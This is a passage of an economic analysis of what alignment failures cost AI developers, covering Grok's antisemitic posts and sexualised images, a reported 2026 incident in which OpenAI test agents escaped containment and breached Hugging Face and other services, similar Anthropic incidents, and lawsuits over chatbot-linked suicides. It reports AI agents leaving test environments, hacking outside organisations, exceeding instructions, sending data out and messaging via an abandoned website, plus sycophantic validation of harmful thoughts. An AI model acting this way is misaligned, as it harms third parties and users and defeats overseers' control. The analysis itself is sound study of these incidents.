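The 2024 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, and Musk announced the values for March 2025. In January 2026 xAI sought $15 billion and raised $20 billion, according to Sacra. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) first reported the price in the sale to SpaceX, and xAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, has since confirmed it.

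The January funding round is better evidence of xAI's value than the mergers. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in March 2025 and again in February 2026, so nobody negotiated the $80 billion or $250 billion valuations at arm's length. Outside investors in the January round put in their own money knowing about the posts.

The posts may still have lowered xAI's valuation in the round. If they lowered it by 5%, for example, investors would otherwise have valued the company at about $242 billion instead of $230 billion. That $12 billion difference would be sixty times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract, but nobody outside the negotiations could have seen it, especially while enthusiasm for AI was pushing valuations up.

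Isolating the effect of Grok's reputation has become even harder since the merger. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and within days was the world's fifth-largest company by market value, according to ABC News' *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why* (2026). Its AI business took in $7.56 billion between July and September 2026, more than nine times as much as a year earlier.

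That growth is weak evidence of whether customers trust Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the total includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, which at the full rate would be $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the AI revenue. A company that rents SpaceX's computers to run its own models has no reason to care what Grok posts. Investment in the AI business was also still high, at $16.4 billion in that quarter.

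### Why the penalty was so small

Musk's access to capital partly explains why xAI withstood the episode. A start-up that depended on revenue from customers might not have survived losing them, but xAI was already losing far more than its government contracts could bring in, and investors were covering the difference. They were betting on future models and data centres, and the posts did little to change those prospects. Shareholders also have little power to punish Musk for a failure except by selling their shares. According to SpaceX's prospectus, he would control the election of its board.

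Gruenbaum's email makes political access the best explanation for xAI's return to GSA's list. Political access explains the Pentagon's contract less well, because that award came while Musk and Trump were still feuding. Musk did still have allies in the government, though, and xAI had hired Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff. The GSA deal came days after Trump and Musk publicly shook hands, and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, took it as a sign of warmer relations. But the White House had reportedly given its order about four weeks earlier.

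GSA might well have signed with xAI without the order. It was making deals with all the leading American developers, and its testers had concluded that Grok 4 met their guidelines. The order may have sped up the deal by a few weeks, or it may have saved a deal that GSA's staff would otherwise have dropped. The public evidence doesn't show which. A developer can also lose government business for political reasons when its chatbot has caused no scandal. In 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA publicly supported him.

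X also protected Grok's consumer business, because people who use Grok there get it as part of a network they joined for other reasons. To abandon it completely, they would have to ignore a prominent button or leave X. X's paid subscriptions also include extra access to Grok, and revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025. But X made the failure much more public, because anyone there could read and share antisemitic replies that would each have reached only one person in a private chat. In the expected-cost formula, X raised the chance that a failure would become visible and lowered the loss once it did.

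The buyers' hurry is the explanation that applies most widely, since it would protect any leading developer. The Pentagon's AI office boasted that its contracts showed defence purchasing could "move at the speed of emerging technology". By hiring four developers at once, it also reduced its dependence on each, so it could take a chance on one with a bad record. Such a buyer could easily consider the fault resolved, because the developer had traced and removed it within a week.

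That view was defensible if xAI's account of the cause was correct. By that account, Grok misbehaved for 16 hours because of instructions that xAI could delete, so the episode tested buyers' patience only briefly. An agency could also check for the same behaviour before it signed. If the fault had been in the model itself, and xAI could not find or remove it, even a hurried buyer would have had a reason to wait.

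## OpenAI's 2026 breach of Hugging Face and the research it delayed

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The consequences lasted much longer than those of Grok's posts, whose cause xAI found and removed within a week. OpenAI twice halted part of its training and was still disclosing new incidents in late September. Its public products kept running, so it lost more in research time, which has no market price, than in sales.

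The breach was an alignment failure, although OpenAI had created some of the conditions for it. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had reduced the models' usual refusals to hack because the test measured how well they could do it. The company wanted the models to hack inside the test, but they attacked a real company. Two OpenAI employees described the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August. They said several times that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend", according to Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*.

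### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had gained access to some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, and on 28 July it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

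OpenAI's breach prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS, and it found three in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. Anthropic had not noticed these incidents when they happened earlier in the year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July.

Anthropic's incidents had a similar outcome to OpenAI's but perhaps a different cause. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on their test, while Anthropic found no sign of this in its own. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, attributes Anthropic's incidents to the way an outside testing partner had set up its network. If so, human error explains more of Anthropic's incidents than of OpenAI's, though neither company intended its models to enter real companies'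 systems.

More cases followed in August. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta also disclosed an incident.

In late September OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents had sent data from its training and testing systems to outside websites, according to press reports summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and OpenAI said it could not notify the people affected. Its agents had also breached an Australian government website and gone beyond their instructions on American government sites. OpenAI warned the American agencies, though the Securities and Exchange Commission said that "no nonpublic information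 was accessed" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The largest number in circulation comes from Mills (2026), who reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These include failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately provoked their models, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. A company that runs more tests will find more incidents. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many failures could have cost a developer money.

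These disclosures do show how one failure can expose others. The expected-cost formula treats the chance that a failure becomes visible as fixed, but the Hugging Face breach raised that chance for every similar failure in the industry, including past ones. Anthropic's three incidents had not harmed it for months, until OpenAI's breach gave it a reason to look. OpenAI had older incidents too. A letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published on 9 September quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

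### What can be counted

Few of the costs have a price. In the table, a GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

| Cost to OpenAI | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 3 million GPU hours by early August, worth $4 million to $15 million | OpenAI's count, outside experts' prices |
| First training pause | Two weeks in late July | OpenAI's account, no price |
| Largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI's account, no price |
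| Second training pause | About four weeks, from 25 September to 23 October | Dates of announcements, no price |
| Slower work on the model Astra | At most 27 days between the slowdown and the release | Dates of announcements, separate cause |
| Extra monitoring | About 20% on top of the computing it monitors | OpenAI's estimate |
| Hugging Face's request | $100 million of computing power | A request that OpenAI had not accepted by 27 July |

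The investigation is the only item with both a quantity and a dollar estimate. OpenAI used its own AI agents to scan more than 7 billion log entries. The investigation took three million GPU hours, equivalent to roughly 6,000 chips running without a break for three weeks. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that the computing was probably worth about $7 million. Their figures imply between $1.33 and $5 per GPU hour, depending on which chips OpenAI used.

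OpenAI may not have spent any extra money on this, because it could have used chips that its research budget already covered. The loss would then be whatever those chips would otherwise have produced. If they would have served paying customers at the 70% margin that The Information reported for OpenAI's computing, $7 million of computing would have brought in about $23 million in sales.

Even $23 million is small for a company that valued itself at $852 billion in March, but the estimate stops in early August and the investigation continued after that. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a 38-page report, published on 26 August, for which OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. A month later, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity. Nobody has published what the company spent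 on staff time or outside help.

### The first pause and the model Astra

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by scores, as with GPT-4o) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

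*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. At Black Hat, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so the slowdown extended beyond the runs it had formally paused.

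The breach's role in this is less clear than the sequence of events suggests. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also cited Astra, a model it was about to release.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI said that Astra had no part in the breach. The company would therefore have had to slow Astra's development even without the breach, so it would be wrong to blame the breach for the whole delay.

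The two-week pause in late July came before the announcement about Astra, so the breach probably caused most of it. After 7 August the two causes are harder to separate, because a security measure introduced that month could have been a response to the breach, to Astra or to both. OpenAI would probably have needed better isolation for its test systems soon anyway. If so, the breach brought that expense forward, which costs less than an expense the company could have avoided altogether.

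OpenAI also had reasons to shape its account. A company preparing to sell shares would want investors to see a pause as planned caution rather than clean-up after an accident. It may also gain from stressing how much it gave up by pausing, since a sacrifice makes the caution look more sincere.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown on 7 August. The slowdown can't have delayed the model by more than 27 days, and the delay was shorter if the model wasn't ready on 7 August.

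### The second pause

On 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, because an agent had left its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but according to Parekh's summary of Fortune's reporting, nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI published in August, its teams should pause an activity if they can't dismiss an urgent alert within 30 minutes.

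OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, yet the second pause lasted twice as long as the first. Training resumed on 23 October without access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause also covered more than the first, stopping evaluations of the newest models and any internal use that involved tools, as 北京商报 reports, while ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running normally.

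OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and said it would start a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned. Abandoning a run is a bigger loss than pausing it because it wastes part of the computing already done. OpenAI has not published how far the run had got, so the loss could be anything from a few days' work to a large part of a new model.

The pauses are therefore evidence that a visible failure can cause a developer to lose something it values highly. They are weaker evidence of market pressure, because OpenAI chose to stop and its customers had not forced it to. A less cautious company could have patched the holes and kept training, and it would have paid for little more than the investigation.

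In response to its own incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze part of its reinforcement learning set-up and paused training it considered non-essential, according to 北京商报. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the transferred labour alone is worth $75 million a year. That is ten times the central estimate for the cost of OpenAI's investigation, even though Anthropic's incidents attracted less attention.

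### Claims and official inquiries

Hugging Face had an obvious claim against OpenAI but did not immediately sue. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

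Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the full records of what its agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The request is not a measure of the damage, for which Hugging Face had published no figure. At the roughly $2.33 per GPU hour implied by Forlini's central estimate, $100 million would buy about 43 million GPU hours, or 14 times what OpenAI had used to investigate. Supplying that computing power might cost OpenAI much less than $100 million. At a 70% margin, for example, it would cost $30 million.

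Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that was not the main victim, filed the first lawsuit over the breach. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September and alleged that roughly 700 agents had taken part (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Such an order could hurt OpenAI more than damages would if it restricted how the company tests its models. OpenAI called the case "without merit" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

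Officials had mostly asked questions. Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and to explain why the outside investigators had received data on only one week. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI, and CTech reports that the European Commission held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Answering such letters takes lawyers' and engineers' time, but that expense is trivial relative to OpenAI's spending unless a fine or a new rule follows.

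### Whether investors reacted

OpenAI had no traded shares in 2026, so the closest measure of a market reaction is the share price of its large investors. The most striking fall was at SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with a large stake in OpenAI. Its shares fell about 13% on 26 June because of reports that OpenAI's stock market listing might be delayed, not because of the breach.

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that the intrusion had happened "earlier this week", so it began no earlier than Monday 13 July, 17 days after the fall. The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July. The breach therefore cannot have caused the fall or the reported delay.

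OpenAI may, however, have known of related problems by then. Blumenthal's letter cites researchers who suggest that by June the company was aware its agents were exchanging messages through an abandoned German website. Such problems could have made managers less keen to take the company public quickly, but there is no evidence that they did.

An event study of the breach itself would start on the first trading day after each disclosure. For SoftBank that is 22 July, because Tokyo's market had closed before OpenAI published its statement on Tuesday, US time. The second pause became widely known over a weekend, so the day to examine for both SoftBank and Microsoft, another large OpenAI shareholder, is Monday 28 September.

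The July date is the better of the two because the news that OpenAI was responsible came all at once. In September the news leaked out over several days, beginning with the Australian breach. President Trump also met China's president that week and agreed to share information on AI dangers, then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". News like that could move the shares of every company exposed to AI, regardless of what OpenAI's agents had done.

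Microsoft is also too large to be a sensitive gauge. Suppose it is worth $3 trillion and owns a quarter of OpenAI. At the same 3% threshold as after Bing Chat's failure, only a fall of at least $90 billion would stand out. For Microsoft's stake to lose that much, OpenAI as a whole would have to lose:

$90 billion ÷ 0.25 = $360 billion

That is 42% of OpenAI's March valuation. A breach that wiped $50 billion off OpenAI would be invisible in Microsoft's share price.

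SoftBank's shares may have the opposite problem of exaggerating news about OpenAI. If OpenAI made up 40% of SoftBank's value, a 13% fall would imply that OpenAI had lost about a third of its value (13% ÷ 0.4 = 32.5%). Listing some months late is hardly that damaging. Investors were probably also worried about when SoftBank could turn its stake into cash, or were reacting to something else. A fall in SoftBank's shares after the breach could likewise overstate OpenAI's loss.

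### Funding and customers after the breach

OpenAI's own fundraising is more direct evidence, though it provides only two data points. In September, when the breach had been public for weeks, OpenAI set a target valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, 64% above its March valuation, so it evidently did not expect the breach to put investors off. By December, according to EconoTimes, it had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 and, with demand weaker than hoped, cut the target to $1.25 trillion.

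The breach and the September disclosures came before that $150 billion cut and could have contributed to it, whereas the fall in June preceded both. Other explanations fit the dates equally well. Anthropic listed its shares in November, ten days after releasing a model that outscored OpenAI's best, and competed for the same investors' money. OpenAI's first target may also have been too ambitious.

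Forlini argued in August that OpenAI's handling of the controversy would probably affect its share price when it listed. Even a 1% reduction in a $1.25 trillion valuation would be $12.5 billion, more than 800 times the highest estimate of the investigation's cost. The largest cost of the breach may therefore be its effect on OpenAI's valuation, which nobody can measure. The investigation has the best cost figures, but its cost is almost irrelevant by comparison.

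Customers had less reason to react than investors, apart from any loss of trust. Unlike Microsoft with Bing Chat, OpenAI did not withdraw or restrict a product, and it launched Astra seven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The leaked images affected users directly, but OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default, so the companies that pay it most had some protection from that kind of leak. A large loss of sales is therefore unlikely, though some companies may have chosen another supplier.

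### What a pause costs a leader

The value of lost research time depends on how fast the field is moving. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If OpenAI's own progress followed that trend and a two-week pause stopped it completely, the loss would be:

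14 points × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.5 points

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, gaining five points takes more than four months. The half point lost to the first pause is only about a tenth of that gap, so the pause alone would not explain why OpenAI fell behind.

The gap partly reflects release dates. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra, and the trend would add about 2.6 points in that time regardless of which company made the next model. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so any delay from the pauses did not leave OpenAI far behind for long.

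Half a point may still underestimate the delay. It leaves out the second pause, which brings the total to about six weeks and the loss to 1.6 points, or a third of the November gap. It also leaves out the largest planned training run, which stayed on hold after the first pause ended, and the work OpenAI lost when it abandoned the September run. Engineers who spend a month moving experiments to secure systems aren't designing new ones. Delays can also compound, because AI companies use their best models to help with research. If a stronger model arrives two weeks late, the research it would have sped up also comes later.

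The extra monitoring could matter more than either pause because it has no end date. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. If half of the company's research computing needs monitoring, the same amount of research takes 10% more computing, and with a fixed supply of chips OpenAI can do about 9% less research (1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91). If progress fell in proportion, OpenAI would lose 1.3 points every year, more than twice the loss from the two-week pause. The real loss is probably smaller, since researchers can drop their least promising experiments first.

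For other reasons, the calculation may overstate how much of its lead OpenAI lost. It assumes that all progress stopped, when OpenAI had paused only part of its training. Researchers could analyse old results or improve their methods in the meantime, and idle chips could do other work. A company can also recover some lost time by using more computing power in the next training run. The loss is smaller still if a rival slows down at the same time, and Anthropic had also paused some training.

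The commercial cost of the delay depends on how much the next model would earn. If a new model added a hypothetical $5 billion a year to a developer's sales, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $190 million in revenue, 27 times the central estimate for the cost of OpenAI's investigation. The developer would lose much more if a rival released a comparable model in that time and customers signed long contracts with it, and much less if the delayed model was still the best available when it came out.

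## Lawsuits, regulators and insurers

OpenAI chose to stop training after the Hugging Face breach, but courts and regulators can force a developer to accept losses it would not choose. So far they have acted slowly. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, settled with several families and closed its main product to minors. British and European regulators had imposed no fine over Grok's sexualised images by early December 2026, more than ten months after they began investigating.

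### How harm to others becomes a cost

Courts usually make a company pay for harm to others only if there is an identifiable victim, which helps explain why companies' filings rarely mention harms to the public as a whole. The victim must prove that the company breached a legal duty to them, such as the duty to design a reasonably safe product or to warn of known dangers, and that the breach caused the harm. If the victim succeeds, the court awards damages, though many companies settle first.

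Regulators often don't have to prove that any individual was harmed. They can fine a company once they show that it broke a rule, such as a duty to assess risks.

Victims drop out at every step of a lawsuit. Suppose a fault in a chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people and each loss is worth $5 million. If 5% of them sue and 40% of those recover the full amount, the developer pays:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × $5 million = $100 million

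The victims lost $5 billion between them, so the developer bears 2% of the harm.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable in February 2024 for false information from its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

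Moffatt could show that he had relied on the answer, and his loss was easy to calculate. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had to pay because it had deployed the chatbot, regardless of who built it. The case was about an error, not an alignment failure, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and that reasoning would apply whatever caused a chatbot to mislead customers. However, the ruling has limited influence because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts.

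A developer can win when one of the steps is missing. ChatGPT gave a journalist the false claim that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had no losses to show.

### Suicides and other harm to chatbot users

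Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with the company's chatbots. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

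Character Technologies argued that the US First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech at that stage, and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That ruling helps other families because under product liability law a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was not careless.

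In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so the cost of one of the most important cases about chatbot harm is not public. The settlement also ended the case before a higher court could review Conway's reasoning, and another judge may disagree with it.

The effect on the product is easier to see. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said these users were less than a tenth of its total, but the restriction was more lasting than Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since regulators and senators were also pressing the company.

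Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that GPT-4o validated his most harmful thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic, so the suit concerns the version before that update.

OpenAI's defence mainly disputed causation. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his "misuse" of the product had contributed to any harm. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If that happened in Adam's conversations, the model departed from its developer's stated intentions, which would make the case an alignment failure.

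The Raines later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its published rules on how ChatGPT should handle talk of suicide, in order to keep users engaged. If that is true, much of the behaviour was a design choice, and the company could be in a worse legal position, since juries tend to punish deliberate decisions more heavily than accidents. A developer that publishes rules for how its models should behave therefore gives plaintiffs evidence, whether the model broke the rules or followed bad ones.

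OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began working on ways to estimate users' ages. By early 2026, no jury had decided whether a chatbot caused a suicide, but the number of suits kept growing. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death, and notes that Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

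Two other claims come from people who survived. Carroll (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* that a man with bipolar disorder alleges the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says its medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT planned how she would reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

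Encouraging a user's mania looks like sycophancy, which is an alignment failure, while giving a dangerous medicine schedule may be an ordinary error. The distinction matters less in court than in a study of alignment, because either can be evidence of a defective product. Since lawsuits can involve both kinds of failure, their number overstates how often alignment failures lead to legal claims.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

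In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it put women and sometimes children into revealing clothes or degrading poses. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported in April 2026 that one group of researchers estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse images.

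Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 over sexualised images of real people. Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed within a week. X at first let only paying subscribers generate images on the network, and the British government objected that this merely turned the abuse into a premium service. xAI then said it had blocked requests for such images. By early February all three countries had restored access.

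The blocks probably cost little. If the three countries had provided a tenth of the $3.2 billion that xAI and X took in during 2025, losing all revenue from those countries for three weeks would have cost about $18 million, roughly what xAI lost per day that year. The true cost was almost certainly lower, since most of X's revenue does not depend on Grok.

X blamed its users. Its safety account warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). *Grok-Skandal* (2026) reports that xAI also sued some users in July. Users misused Grok by deliberately asking for the images, and those who made abusive images of children deserve most of the blame for them.

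But users needed only a photograph and a short request, without the elaborate tricks that usually get a chatbot past its safeguards. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. xAI also advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content. The fixes seem to have been incomplete, because dozens of sexual deepfakes, including some of celebrities and an American politician, were still accessible on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

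Vergnolle concludes that somebody at xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, Grok's undressing of adults in images was closer to a design choice than an alignment failure, since Grok did roughly what its developer had allowed. But Grok departed from what the company said it should do when it produced sexualised images of children. xAI's own rules prohibited them, and Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

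British and European law requires large platforms to anticipate misuse and reduce the risk of it, so a platform that lacks safeguards can be breaking the law even if users made every harmful request.

### Two investigations without a decision

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January to find out whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people from it (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Three weeks later, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Act covers networks on which users share content, so Ofcom could investigate X as the deployer of Grok but not xAI as its developer.

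In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts. They found that accounts of unverified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, though the fault had little to do with Grok. X fixed it, and on 14 October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without a finding to focus on illegal content. It had still not issued even a provisional decision against X. Ofcom could also ask a court to block X in Britain, but officials spoke of a "high bar" for doing so (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

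The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that the risks "seem to have materialised". heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the Commission had to rely on Grok's connection to X because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force. X had not assessed the risks before adding Grok to the network.

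Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". This looks like strong evidence against X, but the Commission had reached no decision by 3 December 2026, and American officials were pressing it to enforce the Act less strictly.

An EU ban on AI systems that digitally undress people began to apply that same week. It came too late to cover the images of early 2026, but a developer whose system produces such images again could face a penalty under the AI Act, without regulators having to go through a social network.

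### Maximum fines and actual ones

The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of annual revenue, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual revenue, whichever is greater, for practices it prohibits.

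The table applies these percentages to two revenue figures. The first is the $3.2 billion that xAI and X earned in 2025, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year*. The second is four times the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI business earned between July and September 2026.

| Law | Maximum | On 2025 revenue | On the latest quarter, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | $320 million | $3.0 billion |
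| EU Digital Services Act | 6% | $192 million | $1.8 billion |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% | $224 million | $2.1 billion |

Fines normally depend on the last full financial year, so a decision in 2026 would start from the smaller figures. A later decision would raise the maximum fine, because the company is growing so fast. The larger figures are uncertain, however, because about half of that quarter's revenue came from renting computers to other AI companies, and a regulator might not count revenue unrelated to X.

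Even the maximum British fine, $320 million, would have equaled only about 18 days of xAI's losses in 2025. A $3 billion fine would be more serious, but SpaceX could still pay it.

Most fines are well below the maximum. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £700,000 for having no age checks. The largest penalty under the Digital Services Act by July 2026 was the €550 million the Commission imposed on the online marketplace AliExpress over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). That is less than 1% of the revenue of AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba.

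X itself has paid proportionately more. The Commission fined it €120 million (about $140 million) in December 2025 over misleading verification badges and other breaches of transparency rules, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した* on the Japanese page 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. The fine was a little over 4% of what xAI and X earned that year. If the Commission fined X that heavily for transparency breaches, a fine close to the ceiling is plausible for images of abused children.

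OpenAI now faces the same risk in Europe. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that in 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act's extra rules for the largest services. A future failure in Europe could therefore cost the company up to 6% of its revenue.

### What SpaceX has set aside

SpaceX's accounts give a better idea of expected costs than the legal maximums do. American accounting rules require a company to record a legal loss in advance once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. By December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is a sixth of what xAI and X earned that year.

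The provision had shrunk to $354 million by August 2026, according to MLex (2026). SpaceX may have paid some claims or revised its estimates of others, so the drop does not show that the risk from Grok had fallen. Both figures also include matters unrelated to the images. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, mentions privacy lawsuits and patent disputes. Neither includes losses that SpaceX considers possible but not probable, and a large fine might fall into that category.

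In the same investor filing, SpaceX warned that investigations into xAI could limit its access to markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. Permanently losing a large market would cost far more than $354 million, but the short Asian blocks suggest that governments restore access once a developer makes credible promises.

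### Why insurers exclude AI

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which most businesses buy to cover claims for injury, property damage or defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drew up a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It excludes almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI.

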